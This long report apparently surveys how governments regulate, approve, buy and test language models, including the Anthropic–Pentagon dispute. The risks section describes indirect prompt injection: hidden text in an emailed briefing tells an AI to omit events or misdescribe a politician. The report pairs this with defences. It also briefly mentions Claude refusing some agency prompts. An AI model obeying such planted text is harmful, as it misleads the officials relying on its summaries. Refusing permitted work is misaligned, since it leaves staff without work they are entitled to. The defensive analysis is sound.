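Diplomacy is not on that list, so the Act covers a foreign ministry's office chatbot that drafts consular letters and summarises the press. Using the chatbot for some national security work as well would not exempt it, because that would not be its only purpose. A ministry could keep a separate system for that work. In practice, the Act requires little for an office chatbot, since its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses that does not include ordinary drafting. A smaller duty applies to any body, such as a press office, that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. It must disclose that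 the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Britain is outside the EU, and its defence ministry has its own policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Published in 2024, it turns five ethical principles from 2022 into more detailed directives. The policy requires annual statements from the ministry's 17 defence organisations. In October 2025, the ministry reported that over half of these organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so as many as eight had not. A minority had not yet started using AI.

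JSP 936 binds British defence organisations more firmly than the six tenets bind the Pentagon, because a senior person has to sign a statement each year. But each team must work out what the principles mean for its own tool, and most risks stay at local level unless a manager escalates them. JSP 936 is departmental policy, so the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. It does not cover the Foreign Office, whose staff have to rely on their own acceptable-use policy for Copilot.

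### One model, three uses

Suppose a press officer asks a language model on an unclassified government network to summarise the morning's newspapers. In the United States, M-25-21 applies, but the use is not high-impact because no significant decision depends on the summary. Her only binding duties are to follow her department's terms of use and its rules on records. Checking the summary against the articles is good practice but not required. Her duties change if an ambassador starts using the summaries to decide when to evacuate staff, because a significant decision then depends on them.

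A Homeland Security officer who decides asylum claims might ask a language model to rank 30 reports on conditions in the applicant's country by relevance, read the top five and refuse the claim. Her department forbids staff to deny a government benefit solely on the basis of AI output, and asylum is normally treated as an immigration benefit. She has probably kept to the rule because she read five genuine reports and made the decision herself, even if she never read the report describing attacks on people like the applicant because the model ranked it twentieth.

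Testing was required only if the department calls the ranking high-impact. It should, because the ranking determined which evidence she saw. Even then, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in its directive, including the ban, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and objected that the officer need not tell Congress or the public. His criticism is fair when applied to the department's own ban, but a waiver of the high-impact controls in M-25-21 would still need public disclosure.

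If the State Department had produced the ranking and passed it on, its officials would have made the high-impact decision, and the asylum officer might not know that a model was involved. The EU's AI Act is stricter on this use. It lists tools that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing evidence, as high-risk. It exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence the decision, but a ranking that leaves 25 reports out of the reader's view would be unlikely to qualify.

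Finally, a planner asks the classified version to draft an order for a real operation. This is command and control on a national security system, so M-25-21 no longer applies, and Trump has rescinded the framework that used to apply instead. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover drafting text, and the six tenets are advisory. In Britain, the planner's organisation would have to account for the tool under JSP 936. The EU Act would not apply.

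The planner therefore has fewer public, AI-specific duties than the asylum officer, although his mistakes could kill people. The law of armed conflict still governs the order, and the commander who signs it is responsible for it however it was drafted, but that does not ensure that anyone checks the draft in time. Until the planner can read the new policy for national security systems, his unit would do well to follow M-25-21's high-impact practices voluntarily. Trump asked for the two sets of rules to be as consistent as possible, so most of that work should still be useful under the new policy.

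## Approving the system for sensitive information

An American agency also needs security approval before it can run a language model on its network, whatever staff intend to use it for. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the harm a failure would cause. At the end of the approval process, an official decides whether the remaining security risks are worth taking and, if so, formally accepts them by signing an authority to operate.

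### Rating the data

To approve a system, officials first assess how much harm would follow if outsiders read its data (a loss of confidentiality), if someone changed the data without permission (integrity), or if staff could not reach it when needed (availability). Under federal standards, they rate each as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating applies to the whole system. A day's outage of a system full of embassy cables might rate low, but a leaked name could get someone killed, so the system is rated high, known as "FISMA High".

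A FISMA High approval does not allow classified documents onto the system. IBTimes UK mistakenly called it the government's highest security classification.

Under the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), state officials rate the system, its data and the business process it supports, then use the highest of the three ratings. This suits language models better than rating the data alone, because a chatbot that holds only public documents can still do serious harm if someone relies on it for a safety decision.

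The Pentagon adds its own scale for commercial clouds. The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), lists four levels.

| Impact level | What the cloud may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information cleared for public release, and some that needs minimal access control |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) |
| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems |
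| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

The owner of the data decides whether it is CUI, and the official who will sign the approval chooses the impact level, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). DISA requires Impact Level 5 (IL5) for unclassified national security information, however, because the extra controls for national security systems start at that level.

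StateChat's FISMA High rating therefore describes how bad a failure would be, while GenAI.mil's IL5 rating describes which Pentagon data its cloud products may hold.

### Controls, tests and a signature

The rating determines the minimum security controls, which come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue and include strong sign-in, encryption, logging and backups. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) also covers contract terms at this stage, since some controls work only if the supplier has agreed to them.

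The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) is the fullest public account of a military chatbot's approval. NIPRGPT met the control standard for national security systems. Meeting that standard does not settle whether NIPRGPT was legally a national security system, the question that determines whether M-25-21 applies. Independent assessors checked the controls, and a Pentagon red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, tested both the infrastructure and the models.

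The Air Force did not publish the results. It treats the design, security measures and incident plans as controlled information. That is reasonable, because the details would help an attacker, but it means outsiders have to rely on the Air Force's own account. The Army, which could presumably have asked for the file, had blocked NIPRGPT three months before the FAQ came out.

According to a single anonymous source, a former defence official who spoke to Tucker, DISA builds the environment in which a model will run for GenAI.mil. This means finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling the data and anticipating what people will ask. The official said that the National Security Agency meanwhile looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

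A system may need more than one approval. DISA gives a cloud product a provisional authorisation, which Microsoft tells its customers spares each office from examining the product from scratch. The authorisation covers only that product, so an IL5 accreditation for ChatGPT Mil does not cover the public ChatGPT. An office that builds its own application on an approved cloud still has to get the application approved. A supplier that calls a tool "authorised" could mean any of these approvals, so a buyer should ask which one.

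The authorising official then reads the test results and the list of unfixed flaws, and decides whether to approve the system. The Department of Energy wants officials to accept AI risks at the lowest appropriate level so that it can deploy tools faster. An official close to the work understands what the tool is for and can decide quickly. But she may be under pressure to meet a launch date, and if the tool has access to every embassy's cables, she is accepting a risk for people who do not report to her. Low-level acceptance makes sense for a tool that uses one office's files.

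Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. DISA's security staff watched NIPRGPT for threats, with automatic alerts on its logs and known vulnerabilities. This kind of monitoring is good at catching intruders but much less likely to catch an authorised user who receives a document she should not see, because her session looks normal. The official who approved the system should also review it again when it gets a new model, data source or web connection, because she accepted the risks of the old version.

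### Why StateChat took a year

The State Department sought FISMA High approval from the start, although this made the early work more complex. A lower approval would have limited StateChat to non-sensitive material, and the department thought few diplomats would use it. Its security and governance teams had no complete method to follow for generative AI, so they had to work out how to assess the platform's effect on privacy, what to do with machine-written records and how staff could safely build their own tools.

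They also sought approval for a shared platform, not just one chatbot. This took longer but saved time later, because the same security arrangements then supported the tools that staff built for themselves. But a weakness in the shared platform can affect every tool that runs on it.

The year of approval work did not delay every user. After the first tests, StateChat received a conditional authority to operate, which let the team begin wider trials. The department has not published the approval dates. StateChat's funding began in May 2024, and according to Smith it had been in department-wide use for a year when the survey opened in August 2025. Unless the approval work started well before the funding, thousands of people were using StateChat before it received full approval. It still could not search cables in March 2025.

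Giving testers early access while keeping the most sensitive data out of the system is a good compromise, because they find faults before those faults can expose a contact's name. An agency whose staff mostly edit public documents could aim for a lower rating and finish the approval process sooner.

### A secure system can give false answers

Security approval is weak evidence that a model's answers are true. The term "integrity" is easy to misread, because in security it means that nobody has altered data without permission. If StateChat summarises a meeting that never happened, the summary still has integrity in this sense as long as it is stored safely.

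When the War Department launched GenAI.mil, it announced that IL5 certification made the platform's tools "secure for operational use". A reader could easily take this to mean that the answers are good enough for operations. DefenseScoop pointed out that the department's announcement of ChatGPT in February 2026 did not address factual errors or leaks. The Air Force, by contrast, told NIPRGPT users that such models are "not authoritative sources" and that they were responsible for checking the output. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* states that even the most secure environment "cannot protect users from misusing GenAI output".

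The State Department's testers looked at both accuracy and security before launch. The department later switched from Claude to GPT-4.1, on President Trump's orders according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*. Much of the security work, such as sign-in and encryption, would still apply to the new model, but any accuracy results for Claude would not. Accuracy therefore needs separate tests, and the results need their own expiry date.

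### Risks that language models add

Ordinary security controls depend on software keeping commands separate from data and showing each user only the files she opens. Language models make both less certain.

Retrieval can show users passages from files they have no right to open. To make internal files searchable, engineers usually let an indexing program read all of them. If the search then runs with that program's rights instead of the user's, a junior officer's question can return passages from a personnel investigation. The system has to check her rights before any passage reaches the model. Telling the model to keep a passage secret is not enough, because users can often get around such an instruction. NIPRGPT kept uploaded files private unless their owner shared them, and controlled access by each user's attributes, such as role or unit. Protecting files is harder when the model can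 search a whole department's records, because even a search that respects every permission will return files that somebody mistakenly left open to all staff years ago.

Harmless items can become sensitive in combination. The Air Force warned NIPRGPT's users about this and asked them to consider the cumulative effect of what they entered. But a system with retrieval picks the documents itself, so the user may not know what it has combined until she reads the answer. By then the sensitive text is already on an unclassified network. Departments need to write rules in advance for the obvious cases, such as lists of one person's meetings or the readiness of several units.

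Documents can contain hostile instructions, a problem called indirect prompt injection. A model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the documents. Someone could therefore email an embassy a report with a line in white type telling any AI system to leave out a certain event. A closed network does not prevent this, because embassies have to accept letters, press releases and reports from strangers. Filters catch some attempts, but it is safer to assume that one will succeed and to limit what the model can then do, above all by preventing it from sending anything outside the network. These limits matter even more for agents, which can act on an instruction as well as repeat it.

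If a model turns an officer's question into a web search, the query may send a contact's name over the public internet. The Department of the Interior therefore allows sensitive data only in approved "work" modes, not in "web" modes that send prompts over public networks. GenAI.mil draws on cached Google results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard*. Searching a cached copy inside the protected environment would avoid the leak, but the Pentagon has not published enough detail to show that searches stay there.

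Suppliers may be able to read prompts. OpenAI has promised not to train its public models on GenAI.mil data, but that does not establish whether an engineer fixing a fault can see a conversation. The government can also read prompts, and NIPRGPT's users had to accept that officials might monitor their use for purposes including misconduct and counterintelligence investigations. There was an exception for privileged communications with lawyers, therapists and clergy.

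| Risk | Control | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval ignores access rights | Check the user's current rights before each search | Slower answers, and months spent correcting old file permissions | A test account with few rights gets text from a restricted file |
| Combined items become sensitive | Written rules that send certain requests to a classified network | Some harmless requests go there too | A classification expert finds answers in the logs that should be Secret |
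| Hidden instructions | Remove hidden text, label outside documents, block outgoing connections | Lost formatting and fewer automatic features | A harmless instruction planted by testers changes an answer |
| Web results mixed with internal data | Web search off by default, with a separate mode for public research | Less current answers | Internal names appear in outgoing searches |
| Supplier reads prompts | Encryption keys held by the government, and access only with an official's approval | Slower repairs | The access log shows a visit that nobody approved |

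People will notice most of these signs only if they look for them. The easiest check is probably the restricted test account, which one person could try every week.

### The Navy's ban on personal information

The Navy allows controlled unclassified information (CUI) on GenAI.mil but bans personally identifiable and protected health information. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) gives Marines both rules.

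The ban on personal information is confusing because Navy staff learn elsewhere to treat such information as CUI. The Department of the Navy's *User's Guide to Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2026) requires a CUI cover sheet inside any package of personal documents sent by post. A clerk who has put that sheet on medical files could reasonably conclude that they may be entered into a chatbot approved for CUI. Taken literally, the ban also covers any document that identifies a person, which includes most rosters and many emails. Staff will have to decide how literally to take it, and their decisions will differ.

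Software can help by blocking anything that looks like a Social Security number, but it will miss a description such as "the only female pilot in the squadron, who is being treated for depression". A department that relies on a rule against entering such information should sample its logs to find out how often people break it.

Agencies can allow personal information in a chatbot instead of banning it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists personal information among the data allowed in DHSChat, the Department of Homeland Security's chatbot, but not in NIPRGPT or the Army's CamoGPT. Allowing it takes more privacy work upfront. For a personnel office, where nearly every task involves personal data, that work is probably worth more than another reminder to users.

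### A question about an opposition leader

Suppose a political officer at an embassy asks an unclassified chatbot to summarise all of the embassy's contacts with an opposition leader.

The system should apply the rule on combinations before it begins a search. Each cable about a person may be harmless enough for an unclassified network, but a full list of dates, places and go-betweens would give the country's secret police a case against him. The system should recognise when a user requests all of one person's contacts and direct her to the classified network. If she needs only his public position on a trade bill, she can narrow the question and continue to use the unclassified network.

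She narrows the search to meetings about the bill in the past month. The system checks her credentials and current access rights, then searches only what she may read. It skips a cable that a neighbouring embassy restricted to six named people. Web search stays off, so nobody outside learns that an American diplomat is asking about this man today.

One of the documents it finds is a briefing paper that someone emailed to the embassy in his party's name. The paper contains hidden text telling AI systems to describe him as a supporter of the bill. The system should remove this text and label the paper as coming from outside. If it misses the text, the summary may be wrong, but the model has no connection through which to send the other cables to the text's author. The label also gives the officer a reason to open the paper before she repeats its claim.

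Her question, the passages and the summary are now stored in a log on a supplier's cloud. The log needs at least as much protection as the cables, and the supplier's engineers should need an official's permission to open it.

Even when every control works, a summary may omit an important meeting because the cable about it was restricted or classified. Telling the user that the system withheld a cable would reveal that one exists. The interface can avoid this by stating on every answer that restricted and classified reports may be missing.

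## Agreeing terms with the model supplier

Many of the controls in a security approval depend on the supplier. If a ministry wants the supplier's engineers to get an official's permission before opening a log, the contract has to require it. The contract also sets out what staff may use the model for. In early 2026 a disagreement over permitted uses ended the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and led to the replacement of the model behind StateChat within days.

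### Lessons from 13 purchases

American agencies have mostly had to work out their AI contracts alone. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA). The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at these agencies and the Commerce Department described six problems: too few technical experts, uncertain rights to data and intellectual property, slow procurement, vague requirements, difficulty in testing, and unpredictable prices.

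The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. Another FEMA team used an existing contract to meet a deadline, and so could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The Army, by contrast, rejected a proposal to license AI for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually.

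NIPRGPT was among the 13. The Air Force bought expert help for it through an agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules, and the Pentagon used another kind of exempt agreement for its 2025 deals with four leading AI companies. Such agreements are more flexible and can attract firms that don't usually sell to the government, but GAO had already found that the kind used for the 2025 deals risks reducing accountability and transparency.

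GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to record what they learn from buying AI, including which contract clauses work, and submit it to a shared repository run by GSA. All four agreed. Sharing these lessons could save later buyers from negotiating a data clause from scratch, but it won't supply the missing experts. GAO chose its cases for variety, so they don't show how common each problem is, and it did not include the State Department in its review.

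### Seven terms to settle

A strict term is not always the better one, because it can raise the price, delay improvements or drive away bidders.

| Term | Case for a strict term | Case for a loose term |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Everyone knows in advance what is off limits | The ministry can meet needs that nobody foresaw |
| Data retention and training | Names of contacts stay under the ministry's control | The supplier can study failures and improve the model for this kind of work |
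| Notice of updates | Staff can retest before the model changes | Security fixes and better models arrive sooner |
| Access for testing | The ministry can check the supplier's claims itself | More firms will bid if they need not reveal trade secrets |
| Logs | Investigators can reconstruct a bad answer | There is less sensitive text to store and protect |
| Incident reporting | Customers learn quickly of faults found elsewhere | The supplier has time to establish the facts first |
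| Exit | The ministry can leave without losing its work | The price may be lower, and staff can use features unique to one product |

If a system holds diplomatic cables, the ministry should strictly limit the supplier's right to retain its data or train models on it. The supplier loses some useful feedback, but a leaked name does more damage than slower improvements to the model. The White House budget office's purchasing memo, M-25-22, requires civilian agencies to include contract terms on the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one vendor.

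How much notice of updates a ministry needs depends on who runs the model. The version of Claude installed on Pentagon systems was static and Anthropic could not alter it remotely, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each replacement before approving it. A ministry whose supplier hosts the model could ask for 30 days' notice and the right to keep using the old version during that period, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

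M-25-22 advises agencies to test with data that resembles the material staff will work with and that the supplier cannot see. A supplier that had seen the data could tune its model to the test. The ministry therefore needs permission to run its own questions. It also needs permission to publish at least a summary of the results, since some software licences restrict publication.

Restricting a supplier's access to logs makes incident reporting more important. Claude's government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could read neither the scores nor the prompts. This protected the Pentagon's secrets, but it meant Anthropic could learn of a fault only if a customer reported it. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem after hearing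 about it. The supplier and the customer should therefore each have a duty to report faults to the other, with a way to describe a fault without sending the secret text that caused it.

Exit terms are easiest to agree before signing, when the supplier still wants the business. They should cover continued service during a handover and the export of files, conversations and saved instructions in a format that other products can read.

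### Two limits that Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the company's usage policy prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The latter broadly means the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

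The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March. In January, Hegseth's strategy memo made "any lawful use" a requirement for all of the department's AI contracts.

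Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

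Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he signed the formal designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

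The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September. The work took longer, and on 11 September the department was preparing to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The argument for each side

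The Pentagon's best argument is that it can't rely on a model whose permitted uses are open to dispute when it needs the model. Suppose a defence system has seconds to fire at incoming missiles and uses a model to sort real warheads from decoys. If lawyers could disagree about whether this counts as autonomous warfare, a commander can't safely build the system around that model. No armed force could accept having to call its supplier in real time for an exception to the supplier's limits. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders offered the Pentagon this arrangement in December.

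There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael complained to CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the product would be of little use to much of the defence industry. But those limits are much wider than the two that, according to the court, Anthropic still insisted on by the end.

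Anthropic's first argument is based on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had based its limits on testing Claude and studying how it fails, and that it was not second-guessing military operations. On this view, refusing to let a language model choose whom to kill is like a manufacturer refusing to certify an engine beyond its tested speed.

Its argument on surveillance is different because the danger comes from the model working well. Amodei wrote that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records of people's movements, purchases and contacts that it previously lacked the staff to combine. A model could turn them into a profile of every citizen. Restricting the model to "lawful use" does little to prevent this if legislators never considered the possibility.

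Anthropic's answer to the charge that it wanted a veto was that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move. This is a good answer if adequate substitutes exist and the customer has time to switch. It is weaker during a war, and CNBC reported that the military used Claude in operations against Iran even after the talks had failed.

The Pentagon had good grounds to reject a contract it found unworkable, but weaker grounds for calling Anthropic a security risk. It had known about the limits for years while clearing the company for secret work, and it kept negotiating after signing the designation.

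### Two statutes, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers similar conduct by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its theory that Anthropic could reach into installed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its claim that it could no longer trust the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose sweeping penalties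 on a critic.

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to MeriTalk, it reasoned that one company's financial loss mattered less than keeping judges from managing military technology "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority held that a risk need not be malicious. The majority accepted as reasonable the department's fear that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, and cited the refused prompts at another agency and an alleged objection by Anthropic to a military operation.

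Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. Anthropic had dealt with the refusals, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. But the appeals judges were deciding only whether Hegseth's view was reasonable. Their technical point was also sound, because training can make a model unreliable even if nobody changes it afterwards. However, this applies to every supplier's model.

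The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin thought he was retaliating for speech, while the appeals court's majority thought he was responding to the refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

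The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader designation and related actions by other agencies. Contractors have to remove Claude from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

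### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published limits look similar to Anthropic's. The company says its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

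If the Pentagon accepted those limits from OpenAI, its dispute with Anthropic can't have been only about the two subjects. The wording probably mattered more. *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* notes that OpenAI's limits leave room for interpretation. A ban on "directing" a weapon might still allow a model to rank targets for another program that fires the weapon. And if a contract both bans a use and permits any lawful use, the parties need to know which clause prevails. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI reportedly agreed to "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't judge whether he was right without the full contract.

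Google and xAI have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, but the evidence is indirect. Both supply GenAI.mil, and Hegseth required the clause in every Pentagon AI contract. He also told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Both companies could still have side conditions like OpenAI's.

### StateChat changes models

The State Department had no part in the argument over weapons, but its staff were the first to be affected. Within days of Trump's order, the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 in StateChat, according to an internal document reported by Nextgov/FCW. Staff who had built custom chatbots on Claude had until 6 March, one week after the order, to move them to another approved model.

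The switch moved the model's training cutoff back about 13 months, from June 2025 to May 2024. The June 2025 date for Claude came from an anonymous source who spoke to Nextgov/FCW. Without retrieved documents, a model trained only to May 2024 would name Bashar al-Assad as president of Syria and Joe Biden as president of the United States. A diplomat would notice those mistakes, but she might not notice if the model named the wrong deputy trade minister for a country she doesn't cover.

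The department described the change as provisional in a memo to staff: "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI" (*US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*, a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, 2026). There is no public confirmation of which model StateChat runs today. Lin's ruling may have removed the legal obstacle to using Claude again, but the department would still have to choose to do so.

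After such a change, the department needs to retest everything that depends on the model's behaviour. It should first repeat its accuracy tests on summaries, translations and answers drawn from cables, with particular attention to events after May 2024. It should also test the standing instructions, because a prompt written to make one model cite its sources may work less well with another, and the custom chatbots, whose owners may have left for another post. Testers should check which legitimate questions the new model refuses, and whether hidden instructions in a document mislead it more easily than they misled the old one. A few days would have been long enough to spot a broken feature, but hardly long enough to run all these tests.

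Some users can switch models more safely than others. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 of its engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and that their migration had "proceeded easily". Programmers can run the code a new model writes to see whether it works, but a policy officer has no equivalent test for a summary of forty cables.

A ministry can reduce its dependence on one supplier by keeping a second model approved and tested, even if few people use it. It would have to pay for two sets of tests and maintain instructions that work with both models. A small ministry may not be able to afford this for every task, but it could cover the few that an embassy relies on in a crisis. Contractors face the same problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors who rely on Anthropic's models risk legal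 trouble and disruption. A ministry should ask which models its contractors use, because through them it may depend on a company with which it has no contract.

### Is a supplier's usage policy a form of oversight?

Anthropic could not oversee how Claude was used on the Pentagon's systems because it could not read prompts or switch off the model. Lin described the company's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press. Ministries should therefore not count a supplier's usage policy as one of their own checks.

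A policy can still do some good before the contract begins. It makes the buyer explain why it wants a use that the maker considers unsafe, and in this case it brought the issue into public view. It works badly once the contract has begun. Anthropic came closest to overseeing a particular use when one of its executives asked another contractor about Claude's part in an operation. Michael listed that question among the signs of hostility that justified the designation. Other suppliers will have noticed, and may now keep quiet about problems the military would want to know about.

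If a firm says before signing a contract that it will not sell for a certain purpose, the government can still find another seller or build its own system. But a firm that reserves the right to approve individual operations takes on decisions that belong to officials answerable to voters. Michael accuses Anthropic of seeking that right, while Lin found no evidence that it wanted more than its usage policy, with exceptions on request. A ministry can avoid this argument by accepting only fixed limits, defined with examples, that the supplier cannot reinterpret during an operation.

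When only one company makes a good enough model, its refusal to sell works like a veto. But the government also has a great deal of power if it can blacklist a company for refusing. In a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is the company's own description, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also concludes that the government could now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

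A company's terms and a defence secretary's memo are both poor places to set permanent rules on surveillance of citizens, because the company can change its terms when it needs revenue and the next secretary can withdraw the memo. Congress could set limits that bind every supplier and every administration, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Contracts are a poor way to set such limits, so a law would also let the two sides concentrate on data, testing and exit.

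## Testing the model on diplomatic and military work

A contract can give a ministry the right to test a model, but the ministry still has to decide what to test and what result is good enough. General benchmarks are little help, because a model that does well on exam questions can still omit a warning when summarising embassy cables. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, similarly argued that without measures for particular tasks, nobody could reliably anticipate how NIPRGPT's models would behave in defence work. A ministry can build a suitable test from its own files. It names the task, collects real cases with agreed answers, defines a serious error, compares the model with unaided staff, sets a pass mark, and repeats the test after every change of model.

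The task should be narrow, such as "summarise up to ten cables on one country for a desk officer who will not open them all". Testers then know how much text to use and what the reader might miss, which "summarising" alone would leave unclear. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, built their test around the daily work of analysts who track cyber attackers. These analysts sort incoming reports, search for more detail and draft their own reports. They rarely receive their work as multiple-choice questions, as Chen, Feng and colleagues point out. The

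 paper also criticises scoring a text by how closely its wording matches a reference answer, which is roughly how Samson and colleagues scored summaries for Amsterdam.

### Cases and answers

A foreign ministry already owns good test material, such as old cables with summaries that its officers wrote at the time. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, shows how to use it. The researchers took United Nations reports that came with a human-written summary, removed the summary and had the model write a new one. For translation, they used the same documents in six languages and tested all 30 directions between them. A ministry could do this with treaties and joint statements that exist in two languages. Unpublished documents are best, because published ones and their translations may be in the model's training data.

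The test should include a few documents that exceed the model's input limit. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses real administrative documents with human-written summaries, but it cuts off any text beyond that limit. If a ministry's own system does the same, a warning on the last page of a long document won't reach the model.

Agreeing on the right answers is harder than finding the documents. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about 415 public reports on geopolitics and security. They asked three analysts to rate the same 100 questions and answers from 1 to 3 on six qualities. All three gave the same score 63% of the time, but most items earned the top score, so much of that agreement could have come from chance. The analysts' agreement averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One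 analyst was consistently stricter than the other two.

A ministry should therefore have at least two experts answer each case separately and then discuss the differences. If they still disagree, the ministry should leave the case out of the error rate, but it can use the case to test whether the model flags ambiguity. When two experienced officers read a minister's speech in opposite ways, for example, a good summary should mention that the speech is ambiguous.

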